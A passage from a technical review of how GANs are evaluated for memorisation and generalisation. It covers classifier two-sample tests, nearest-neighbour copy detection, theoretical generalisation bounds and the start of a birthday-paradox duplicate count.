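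$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a true accuracy of 53% and 2,000 test images, this gives 85% at the 5% level. With 500 test images, it gives only 38%.

Images used to fit the classifier cannot also be used to test it, so a more accurate classifier can give a less powerful test if it needs more training data. For example, a flexible network might reach 55% accuracy but leave only 500 images for testing. The test would then have 72% power, less than a test using a simpler classifier with 53% accuracy and 2,000 test images.

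Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that small classifiers were enough in their experiments. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units always detected the difference between papers on deep learning and papers on learning theory from the same conference, while a standard MMD test detected it 88% of the time. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, both tests were close to perfect.

### What the test found in DCGAN images

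During training, a GAN's discriminator already does much the same job as the classifier in a C2ST. Its accuracy is a poor measure of the generator, however, because it may have overfitted to quirks of that generator's earlier output. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore trained a fresh classifier on images that the GAN had not used. (Critics trained from scratch later became benchmark scores in their own right.)

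They trained many versions of DCGAN on photographs of bedrooms and of faces, varying the size of both networks and training for between 1 and 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then compared each version's output with 10,000 held-out photographs. Tests on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked, because those images contained a faint checkerboard pattern that people hardly notice.

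A result like this can't be used to rank models, so Lopez-Paz and Oquab passed every image through a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs and ran the tests on its features. The scores now differed between models, and in the examples they printed, the high-scoring GANs' images look worse than the low-scoring ones'. They had no objective measure of quality to check the rankings against, but suggested using the scores to choose between models and to decide when to stop training. If the classifier still reaches perfect accuracy on several GANs, they recommended limiting its flexibility or using the area under its training curve as the statistic.

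The checkerboards are a serious problem for detecting memorisation. If a generator reproduced every training photograph with a faint grid on top, a pixel-level C2ST would reject it as strongly as a generator that had copied nothing.

### Checking for overfitting with a classifier

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest running the test twice, once against the training set and once against held-out images. A model that has not overfitted should get similar scores on both. They advise choosing the model with the fewest parameters among those whose two scores are equal and low.

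Equal scores are evidence against copying only if they are also low. If the grid of artefacts lets the classifier reach an accuracy near 100% against both sets, the gap between the scores is near zero whether or not the generator copies.

They also report that Arthur Gretton, a co-inventor of the MMD test, remarked that a large enough generated set would reveal memorisation even without the training set, because some stored images would appear more than once.

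A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a generator replays the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random, and the tester compares 10,000 of its outputs with the 10,000 held-out images, using half of each for fitting. The chance that a generated test image also appears among the 5,000 generated images in the fitting part is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

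A classifier that has fitted its training data perfectly will label these repeats correctly. It will do no better than chance on the rest, which are indistinguishable from fresh real images. Its overall accuracy will be about 52.4%, which is nearly five standard deviations above chance with 10,000 test images. An MMD test with a fixed, fairly broad kernel would almost certainly fail to detect the repeats.

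With an actual GAN, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifiers could tell real from generated images for many reasons, so an extra two percentage points of accuracy from repeats would not stand out.

### Using the classifier's scores

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each estimated probability falls. Suppose a classifier gives three real images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of being real, and three generated images 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55. It classifies all six as real, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet every real image has a higher probability than every generated one, which would happen only 1 time in 20 if the labels were assigned at random.

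Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, therefore use the logit, $f(x)=\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$, where $D(x)$ is now the estimated probability that $x$ is real. Their statistic is the average logit of the real test images minus the average logit of the generated ones:

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{te}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{te}}} f(x) - \frac{1}{|Y_{\text{te}}|}\sum_{y\in Y_{\text{te}}} f(y)$$

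For the six images, this is 1.48 − 0.41 = 1.07. A permutation test sets the threshold. Shuffling the labels of the test images leaves the logits unchanged, so the network does not need to be retrained.

With an ideal classifier, $f(x)$ is the log ratio of the two densities at $x$. The statistic then estimates the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Cheng and Cloninger's test outperformed accuracy-based tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

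*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) uses only the order of the classifier's scores. For each generated image, it computes roughly the share of real images with a lower score. If the two distributions are the same, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the classifier tends to give generated images lower scores, the shares bunch towards 0, and a standard test for uniformity can detect this.

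Their simplest example shows why this helps when the classifier is poor. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 0.5. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0.25 and is right 59.9% of the time. If poor training moved the boundary to 2.25, accuracy would fall to 51.4%, since nearly every point would lie on the same side. A statistic based on ranks would not change, because the points would stay in the same order.

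Bansal and colleagues compared the methods on a diffusion model that reconstructs galaxy images distorted by gravity. They added a bias to the model and measured how often each test detected it at the 5% significance level. They also weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones. One version of the rank test uses a single set of real samples for all comparisons, and the other draws 50 fresh real samples for each generated one.

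| Condition | Accuracy | Ranks, shared real samples | Ranks, fresh real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of full bias, trained classifier | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| 70% of full bias, trained classifier | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| Full bias, 80% random weights | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| Full bias, 95% random weights | 6% | 16% | 2% |

The rank tests also had more power than the accuracy test to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 photographs from blurred, swirled or noisy ones. No method worked well when the weights were almost entirely random, because the order of the scores was nearly random too.

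A simulator can easily supply fresh real samples for every comparison, but someone testing a GAN has a fixed number of held-out photographs and would usually have to reuse the same ones across comparisons. With reused samples, the test's false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for large samples, whereas with fresh samples it is exact at any sample size.

Cross-fitting also saves data. The tester splits the images into several groups and scores each group with a classifier trained on the others, so every image can be used for both training and testing. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) combines cross-fitting with a rank-based statistic.

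### Unequal samples and repeated training

A GAN can produce any number of images, but the held-out set is limited. If a tester compares 10,000 generated images with 1,000 real ones, a classifier that calls everything generated is right 91% of the time. Averaging the accuracies on the two sets lowers this to 50%, but does not fix a classifier that has learned mostly to recognise the larger set. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, show that this kind of imbalance can greatly reduce the test's power.

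Their remedy is to split the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one and train a separate classifier on each block together with the smaller sample. They evaluate all the classifiers on the same test set and combine the p-values using a rule that accounts for their dependence. In simulations with samples of very unequal size, this usually had more power than the alternatives. The simplest solution for a GAN is to generate only as many images as there are held-out ones, but splitting into blocks would let extra generated images add evidence.

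Accuracy also changes from one training run to the next. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates its variance into two parts. The part due to the choice of test examples is at most $1/(4n_{\text{te}})$. The rest comes from the fitting data, the random initial weights and the optimisation, and adding test examples does not reduce it. This second part vanishes under the null hypothesis, because every classifier then has an expected accuracy of 50%. The false-alarm rate is therefore unaffected, but a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between two GANs may only reflect variation between training runs.

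### Leave-one-out nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier requires no training. It gives each image the label of the most similar labelled image. Xu and colleagues used a leave-one-out version, which also avoids splitting the data into fitting and test parts. They pool $n$ real and $n$ generated images, find the nearest other image to each one, and count how often the two have the same label.

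If the two distributions match, an image's nearest neighbour is about equally likely to be real or generated, so the accuracy is close to 50%. If the distributions are far apart, the accuracy approaches 100%. If the generated set is an exact copy of the real set, each image's nearest neighbour is its duplicate, at distance zero and with the opposite label, so the accuracy is 0%. An accuracy well below 50% against training images is therefore a sign of copying.

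The binomial distribution is only a rough approximation here because the classifier's answers are not independent. When two images are each other's nearest neighbours, the classifier gets either both right or both wrong. A permutation test avoids this problem and takes little compute, because the neighbours stay the same when the labels are shuffled.

Xu and colleagues recommend scoring the real and generated images separately. Suppose the real points lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the generated points at 4, 5, 24 and 25. Each real point's nearest neighbour is generated, so the accuracy on real points is 0%. The generated points come in tight pairs, so the accuracy on them is 100%. The average is 50%, the ideal score, even though the generator has collapsed to two small clusters.

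Xu and colleagues found less extreme versions of this pattern in all four GANs they compared with held-out images, using 2,000 images of each kind and features from a 34-layer network. WGAN trains on an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, WGAN-GP is a more stable variant, and LSGAN uses a squared-error loss.

| Source of the second set | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on second set | Overall |
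|---|---|---|---|
| Other real images | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| DCGAN | 75.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| WGAN | 88.0% | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| WGAN-GP | 76.5% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| LSGAN | 80.4% | 93.8% | 87.1% |

These GANs were so far from the real distribution that checking whether accuracy fell below 50% would not have detected copying. If a tenth of DCGAN's outputs had been exact copies of a tenth of the real images, the test's overall accuracy would have fallen only from about 82% to 74%. Detecting the copying would require comparing the accuracy against training images with the accuracy against held-out ones.

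### A simulation with exact copies

Xu and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether this gap reveals overfitting. In place of generated images, they used real ones, some from a sample of the training set and the rest from a held-out set. They increased the share of training images and measured the gap between each metric's score on separate validation images and its score on the training sample.

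The gap grew for nearest-neighbour accuracy, MMD, the Wasserstein distance and FID, but not for the Inception Score or the Mode Score. These two scores measure how confident and how varied an image classifier's labels are for the generated images. The Inception Score does not use real images, so it cannot detect copies of them.

The simulation favoured the metrics in two respects. The copies were exact, and the sample used by the metrics contained all their originals. A GAN that memorises is more likely to return slightly altered training images than exact copies, and a tester often compares only part of the training set.

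Small alterations to a copied image make little difference to nearest-neighbour accuracy. The classifier mislabels a copy and its original as long as they are closer to each other than to any other image. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) checked a similar statistic by adding noise to copies of 200 CIFAR-10 training images, at levels from 2% to 80% of the typical distance between neighbouring images. At every level, the nearest real image to every copy was a training image rather than a held-out one. The statistic therefore detects near-copies as well as exact ones, but it cannot distinguish between the two.

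Guan and Loew (2020), in *A Novel Measure to Evaluate Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried a different alteration. They applied a median filter, which smooths small details, to 2,000 handwritten 8s and compared the results with the originals. They report the test's accuracy $a$ as $1-|2a-1|$, which is 1 when $a$ is 50% and 0 when $a$ is 0% or 100%. The filtered copies scored 0.039, so the accuracy was either 2%, which would indicate copying, or 98%, which would mean the filtered images were easy to tell from the originals.

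Another of their experiments shows that the test did detect the near-copies. They took 20 of the filtered images and repeated each 100 times, which gave a score of 0.775. Every generated image then had identical copies in the set, so the accuracy on generated images must have been 100%, and the score implies an accuracy of 22.5% on real images. More than three quarters of the real digits therefore had one of the 20 filtered images as their nearest neighbour. With all 2,000 filtered images present, at least as many real digits must have had a filtered image as their nearest neighbour, which rules out an accuracy of 98%.

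The same two results again show that a combined score can hide problems. Both sets consisted only of near-copies, yet the one with just 20 distinct images scored far better.

In pixel space, the nearest-neighbour test can miss copies with larger alterations, such as shifting or mirroring, just as a visual search for neighbours can. Feature space may not solve this. Xu and colleagues shifted and rotated real images, but compared them with other images rather than with their originals. Their experiment shows that shifting leaves the distribution of features much the same, but not that a shifted copy stays closer to its own original than to other images, which is necessary for detecting it.

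### When the original is missing from the subsample

Leave-one-out accuracy requires equal numbers of real and generated images. This takes a lot of computation when the training set is large, so testers often compare a few thousand generated images with a random subsample of the training set. Meehan and colleagues point out that most copies then have no original to match. If a generator replays 60,000 training images and the subsample has 10,000, only one output in six has its original in the subsample, and the other five look like new real images.

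They demonstrated the problem with kernel density estimators on MNIST, using a subsample of 10,000 digits. As in the three-point example, an estimator with a very small bandwidth produces almost exact copies of training examples. These estimators scored closest to the ideal 50%, because their copies were real digits with almost no noise and the test had no original to compare most of them with. Estimators with larger bandwidths produced noisier samples, which were easier for the test to distinguish from real digits.

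Using the whole training set does not entirely solve this. If a generator replays $N$ training images and the tester draws $N$ outputs, the chance that a given image never appears is

$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^N \approx \tfrac1e \approx 37\%$$

About 37% of the training images therefore have no copy in the generated set, and some of these will have another training image as their nearest neighbour. So a generator that only copies can score well above 0%. Meehan and colleagues also tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, using training and generated sets of equal size. The accuracy on training images stayed near 50% at every generator setting, but their own test, which measures distances to the training set, indicated copying at most settings.

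### Did DCGAN and WGAN overfit?

Xu and colleagues used the gap between training and held-out scores to test DCGAN and WGAN on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 portrait photographs of celebrities. They set aside 20,000 images for validation and trained each model separately on the remaining 180,000, on 2,000 and on 10. They computed each MMD and nearest-neighbour accuracy score from 2,000 generated images and 2,000 real ones.

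The training and validation scores were nearly the same with 180,000 or 2,000 training images. The validation scores were clearly worse only with 10 images. Xu and colleagues concluded that GANs do not overfit unless they have very few training images, and added that GANs had difficulty memorising even 50.

The result for 180,000 images is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the test could not have detected even complete memorisation. If a generator had memorised the entire training set and returned nothing else, about 22 of 2,000 outputs would have their originals in a random sample of 2,000 training images. These matches would lower the nearest-neighbour accuracy by roughly half a percentage point, which is less than its chance variation.

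The result for 2,000 images is better evidence, because the real sample could cover the whole training set. A generator that only copied its training images would have reproduced about 63% of them among 2,000 outputs, and the classifier would have misclassified all of those originals. Xu and colleagues would have seen a large gap, so neither model was copying on a large scale. Occasional copying is harder to exclude, because if one output in a hundred had been a copy, the accuracy would have changed by less than a percentage point.

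### Searching training and held-out images together

Another nearest-neighbour test avoids subsampling the training images that the generated images may copy. For each generated image, the tester searches the training and held-out sets together and records which set contains the nearest real image. If the sets are equal in size and the model has not memorised its training data, about half of the nearest images should come from the training set.

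The sizes of the two sets matter because the larger set offers more chances of a close match. With a common split of 80% training and 20% held-out data, a perfect model's samples would be closest to a training example 80% of the time. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) therefore balances the two sets before comparing distances. But if the tester balances them by discarding training images, the originals of some copies will again be missing.

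Majhi and Bagchi turned the share of nearest images that are training images into a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images. The null hypothesis is that the model has not used the training images in any way that distinguishes them from the held-out ones. The p-value is exact when the held-out set is a random split of the same data.

Majhi and Bagchi applied the test to diffusion models, variational autoencoders and GANs trained on CIFAR-10 or subsets of it. The test detected all four models that reproduced training images in at least a fifth of their samples. It also rejected the null hypothesis for 7 of the 24 models that reproduced almost nothing, when about one rejection would be expected by chance. They regard these seven as correct detections, because samples can be slightly closer to training images on average without any of them being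 a near-copy, and the test detects that dependence too.

For the same reason, the nearest-neighbour test is not very sensitive to a small number of copies. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of training images. A count of near-duplicates, minus the same count for held-out images, detected 10 copies every time. The nearest-neighbour test was reliable only with about 50 copies or more. Ten copies among 500 samples raise the expected share of training neighbours from 50% to 51%, while chance typically moves it by at least two percentage points.

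## What theory guarantees about GAN generalisation

Two-sample tests examine one trained model at a time, whereas theorists have tried to prove in general that a GAN that does well on its training data must have learned a distribution close to the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues' original proof does not settle this. Manisha and Gujar (2018) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and that it gives no estimate of how many training examples a GAN needs.

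### Defining generalisation

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proposed a definition modelled on classification, where a model generalises if its error on the training data is close to its error on new data. GAN training tries to reduce some distance $d$ between the real distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$ and the generated distribution $\mathcal{D}_G$, but it can only measure that distance on finite samples, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{real}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_G$. The generator generalises with error $\varepsilon$ if, with high probability,

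$$\left|\,d(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}},\mathcal{D}_G) - d(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{real}},\hat{\mathcal{D}}_G)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The number of generated samples can grow no faster than some fixed power of the dimension (polynomially), because training has to finish in a reasonable time.

The definition allows both distances to be large. A generator that always produces the same grey square generalises if the distance between its samples and the real samples equals the distance between the two underlying distributions.

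### Two distances that fail

Arora and colleagues' counterexample is a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with a variance of $1/d$ in each coordinate. When $d$ is large, every sample has a length close to 1, and any two samples are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about $\sqrt2$ apart. If a generator has learned this distribution perfectly, the true distance between the generated and real distributions is zero by any measure.

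The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two finite samples is at its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the samples have no points in common. Enlarging the samples does not change this, and blurring each one with a little Gaussian noise barely lowers the value.

The Wasserstein distance has the same problem, since turning one sample into the other means moving every point by about 1.41. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance is at least 1.1 with high probability unless the number of samples is exponential in $d$. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions, and in that many dimensions the chance that any of a million real points lies within 1.1 of any of a million generated ones is less than $10^{-270}$.

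Now suppose the generator only replays its training points. Nearly all fresh real points lie about 1.41 from the closest training point, so the true Wasserstein distance is well above 1. But if the generator produces an average of 100 outputs per training point, matching those outputs to the training set means moving only about 4% of them by 1.41, because some points appear slightly too often. The sample distance is then about 0.06, compared with 1.41 for the perfect generator, so minimising the Wasserstein distance on samples would favour the generator that copies.

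Photographs have fewer effective dimensions than pixels, so the effect should be weaker for them. Wasserstein GANs also do not minimise the true Wasserstein distance. Their discriminator is a network of limited size, and this limit makes a guarantee possible.

### The neural net distance

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that a discriminator of a given architecture can compute. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ as the largest difference that any of these functions can find between their averages:

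$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal{F}}\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\right|$$

The same formula gives the Wasserstein distance when used with all functions whose output changes no faster than their input, and the MMD when used with the smooth functions of a kernel test. A more general version applies a function $\phi$ to the discriminator's output, where $\phi$ is the logarithm in the original GAN and the identity in a Wasserstein GAN.

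Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distance, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, if each sample contains at least

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

points. Here $p$ is the number of discriminator parameters, and $\Delta$ is the largest absolute value that $\phi$ can take. $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output changes as its parameters change, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast $\phi$ changes. The constant $c$ is the same for all problems, but Arora and colleagues do not give its value. Neither the dimension of the images nor the size of the generator appears in the formula.

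The proof has four steps:

1. Fix one discriminator. The probability that its average over $m$ independent samples differs from its true average by more than $\varepsilon/4$ falls exponentially as $m$ grows.
2. There are infinitely many discriminators, but those with similar parameters give similar outputs. Choose a finite grid of parameter settings such that every possible setting lies within $\varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly $p\log(LL_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)$.
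3. Add up the failure probabilities over the whole grid. With $m$ as large as the formula requires, the total is still tiny.
4. Any other discriminator differs from its nearest grid point by at most $\varepsilon/8$ on the sample and $\varepsilon/8$ on the true distribution, so its error is at most $\varepsilon/2$. The errors for the real and generated samples then add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

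The part of the argument about real data does not involve the generator, so the same training set can be used at every step of training, as long as each new generator produces fresh samples. According to *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025), Ji and Liang tightened the bound in 2018 and also proved a lower bound.

### What a million-parameter discriminator can miss

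The guarantee has a drawback, because the neural net distance between the real distribution and a sample of $m$ points from it, with $m$ as above, is also at most $\varepsilon$. A generator that can produce only those $m$ images is therefore almost indistinguishable from the real distribution to every discriminator with $p$ parameters. About $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ images are enough for this, if we leave out the constant and the terms for $\phi$ and $L$.

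For $p$ = 1,000,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, this is 1,000,000 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 1.4 billion images. If the discriminator's output is its probability of answering "real", an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 limits its accuracy to 55%. Limiting it to 50.5% would take 100 times as many images.

The unstated constant could change these figures considerably. For a Wasserstein objective with outputs between 0 and 1 and a parameter vector of length at most 1, working through the proof with explicit numbers gives about 1.1 billion images if $L$ is 1 and about 3.8 billion if $L$ is a million.

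CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each of these figures is more than 20,000 times larger. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a generator replaying CIFAR-10 would fool a million-parameter discriminator. It gives a number of images that is enough to fool the discriminator, but a far smaller number may also be enough.

The positive guarantee is just as far from practice. With $c$ = 1 and the other terms left out, 50,000 images would satisfy the formula at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 only for a discriminator with about 107 parameters. For networks of realistic size, the theorem shows how the required sample size grows with capacity, but it does not guarantee that any particular GAN generalises.

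The discriminator can miss that a generator produces only a limited range of images because it has a limited number of parameters, and giving it more real images does not fix this. Whether trained GANs do produce such a limited range is an empirical question, which a follow-up study investigated by counting duplicates.

### Why a generator that copies can still generalise

A generator that only reproduces its training set has a neural net distance of nearly zero from that set, measured on samples. If the training set is large enough for the bound to hold, the generator's true neural net distance from the real distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Because the two distances are close, the generator generalises in Arora and colleagues' sense, even though every output is a copy of a training example.

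Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, derived a related bound that makes the reason clear. Let $P$ be the real distribution, $\hat P$ the training set and $Q$ the trained generator's distribution. Then

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q) \le d_{\text{best}} + 2\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,\hat P) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

The first term on the right is the smallest distance from $P$ that any generator in the allowed class could reach, and the last is how far training fell short of the optimum. The middle term is twice the distance between $P$ and the training set. A generator that replays the training set is at that same distance from $P$, so shrinking the distance strengthens the guarantee but also improves that generator's score. Kernel tests with a fixed kernel fail to detect replayed images for the same reason.

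If the training set is much smaller than the bound requires, a generator that replays its training images can have a large generalisation error, because it may be close to those images and far from new ones. A tester can look for this by measuring a neural network divergence on held-out data.

### Discrimination against generalisation

Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of discriminator as a trade-off. A larger set of discriminator functions detects more differences between the real and generated distributions, but estimating the functions' averages takes more data.

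They first show that discriminators with a single ReLU neuron are enough, in principle, to distinguish different distributions. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. If the neural net distance between two distributions is exactly zero, every such neuron has the same average output under both, and so does every weighted sum of neurons. These sums are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the two distributions must be identical.

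In practice, training makes the neural net distance $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ small but not zero, and in high dimensions a small value guarantees little about how close the two distributions are. Zhang and colleagues bound the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is closely related to the Wasserstein distance, by roughly $d_{\mathcal{F}}^{\,2/(d+3)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. Ignoring constants, a neural net distance of 0.001 in 10 dimensions guarantees only that the bounded Lipschitz distance is below 0.35. In 12,288 dimensions, even a neural net distance of $10^{-100}$ gives a bound of only about 0.96.

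In return, the single neuron needs little data. For inputs scaled to length at most 1 and 50,000 training images, its distance exceeds the best that the generator class can achieve by at most 0.056, apart from optimisation error, with 95% confidence. The guarantee weakens for larger discriminators. For any discriminator, it depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions can fit labels assigned by coin toss:

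$$R_m(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m \tau_i f(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\tau_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A discriminator that can fit random labels can also fit the accidents of a particular training set.

Controlling the likelihood as well requires discriminators that can express the logarithm of the ratio between the real and generated densities. Photographs and GAN outputs usually have no such densities, so the bound becomes infinite. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the held-out likelihood sometimes got worse while the GAN loss improved, in GANs designed to have a computable likelihood.

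### Matching the discriminator to the generator

The low-support result considers every possible distribution, including many that a given generator could never produce. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) argue that a discriminator only has to separate the real distribution $p$ from the distributions $q$ that the generator class contains. They look for discriminators that satisfy

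$$W_1(p,q)^\alpha \lesssim d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) \lesssim W_1(p,q)$$

for all such $q$, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $\alpha$ lies between 1 and 2, and $\lesssim$ hides factors that do not depend on $q$. A small neural net distance then implies a small Wasserstein distance, so the generator cannot have left out much of the data.

For Gaussian distributions, single ReLU neurons meet this condition, though the hidden factor grows with $\sqrt d$. For generators that are invertible networks, Bai, Ma and Risteski use the formula that recovers a density from an invertible generator. A network with one layer more than the generator can compute the logarithm of that density, and a slightly larger one can compute the difference between two such logarithms. With discriminators of this form, they prove that

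$$W_1(p,q) \lesssim \left(\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{d^4\log n}{\delta^4 n}}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the neural net distance reached on the $n$ training examples and $\delta$ is the smallest standard deviation of any coordinate of the latent code.

The required number of examples grows as a power of the dimension instead of exponentially. But for a 64 × 64 colour image, $d^4$ is about $2\times10^{16}$, so the guarantee is useful only in low dimensions. A weaker version covers generators with latent codes shorter than the image, provided no two codes produce the same image.

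Bai, Ma and Risteski also trained Wasserstein GANs on points along a circle and a spiral in the plane. The neural net distance, which they measured with a newly trained discriminator, closely followed the Wasserstein distance during training. They conjecture that real GANs lack variety because training does not find a good optimum, rather than because the discriminators are too weak or there is too little data. Experiments in two dimensions are weak evidence that this holds for GANs trained on photographs.

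They also assume in their theorems that some generator in the class produces the real data exactly, although they take earlier results on GANs with invertible generators as a sign that no invertible network generates real images.

The restriction on generators is hard to remove. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography. These stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string. If 100 random bits become 200, only $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible outputs can occur.

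Chen and colleagues assume that a particularly simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, and construct small GAN generators with few layers whose output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance. No discriminator network of polynomial size, depth and rate of change can detect the difference. This holds for a wide family of targets, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In an experiment with a well-known candidate for such a pseudorandom generator, a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish the output from uniform noise. However, Chen and colleagues built their generators by hand and did not show that GAN training would produce one.

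### How fast the error can shrink

The semi-dual optimal transport paper of 2025 distinguishes results like Arora and colleagues' from those that bound the error of the trained generator itself. A review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, sets out a bound of the second kind. Apart from optimisation error, it has four sources of error:

- The discriminators may not approximate all the functions used to judge the result.
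- The generator may be unable to match the training set.
- The training set differs from the real distribution.
- Training uses a finite number of latent codes.

If the judging functions have smoothness $\beta$ and the data have $d$ dimensions, the expected error after $n$ examples is at most of order $n^{-\beta/d}$ or $n^{-1/2}$, whichever is larger, up to a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on this rate in general. When $d$ is more than two and $\beta=1$, which gives a distance close to the Wasserstein distance, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data. If the data have only 20 intrinsic dimensions, 20 replaces $d$, but halving the error still takes about a million times as much data.

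The proof removes the second source of error by making the generator large enough to reproduce the training set arbitrarily closely. A generator that has memorised its training images can therefore achieve the best possible rate. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023) start from this problem in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*. The training set lies within order $n^{-1/d}$ of the real distribution in Wasserstein distance, where $d$ is now the number of latent dimensions, so achieving the optimal rate does not rule out copying.

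Their remedy is to require a smooth left inverse, a function $h$ that recovers the latent code from the generated sample. A replaying generator has no such inverse, because it sends large regions of latent codes to the same image. If $h$ changes at most $L_h$ times as fast as its input, the average distance from a generated sample to its nearest training example is at least

$$\frac{1}{2L_h\left(1+(2V_d\,n)^{1/d}\right)}$$

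where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. With two latent dimensions, 10,000 training examples and $L_h=1$, this is about 0.002. Fresh points spread evenly over a unit square would lie about 0.005 from the nearest of 10,000 training points. The bound thus rules out wholesale replay, but it leaves room for milder data-copying. Ordinary GANs also have no such constraint, although Vardanyan and colleagues propose adding one to the training objective as a penalty.

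Stronger assumptions give faster convergence rates. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (Kühl and Gottschalk, 2026) proves that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and learned distributions shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' counterexample, which concerns the divergence between finite samples. The theorem covers only smooth generators with smooth inverses, which cannot concentrate their output on a finite set of training points.

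The density of the real data must also be smooth and greater than zero everywhere in the cube of possible data points. For images, this means every combination of pixel values must be possible, including pure static. However, the training examples need not be independent, so they can come from a single time series of a sufficiently chaotic system, such as a turbulent fluid.

### Assumptions that practical GANs break

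Most of these results require independent training examples, but photograph collections often contain several pictures of the same scene. Arora and colleagues' bound also requires $\phi$ to be bounded, and the logarithm in the original objective falls without limit as the discriminator's output approaches zero. They note that practitioners often replace it with $\log(\delta+(1-\delta)x)$, which is bounded, using a small positive $\delta$.

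Optimisation is a larger gap in the theory. *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) lists it as a separate source of Wasserstein error, alongside the limits of the two networks and the finite samples. The convergence theorem in Jiao and colleagues' review either assumes that training finds the exact minimum or adds the shortfall to the bound without estimating it. Bai, Ma and Risteski point out that the loss reported in real GAN training is usually not the neural net distance, because measuring that distance would require training the discriminator to its optimum.

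A discriminator can also overfit when it is large relative to the training set. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that discriminators trained with the original GAN loss generalise poorly, which keeps the generator from learning the target distribution. They recommend a zero-centred gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between nearby inputs.

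## Counting duplicates to estimate diversity: the birthday paradox test

In theory, a generator that produces only a limited number of distinct images can fool a discriminator of limited size. Nobody can look through everything a trained GAN might produce to count its distinct images, so Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed estimating the number from a few hundred samples by checking how soon images repeat.

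### From repeats to an estimate

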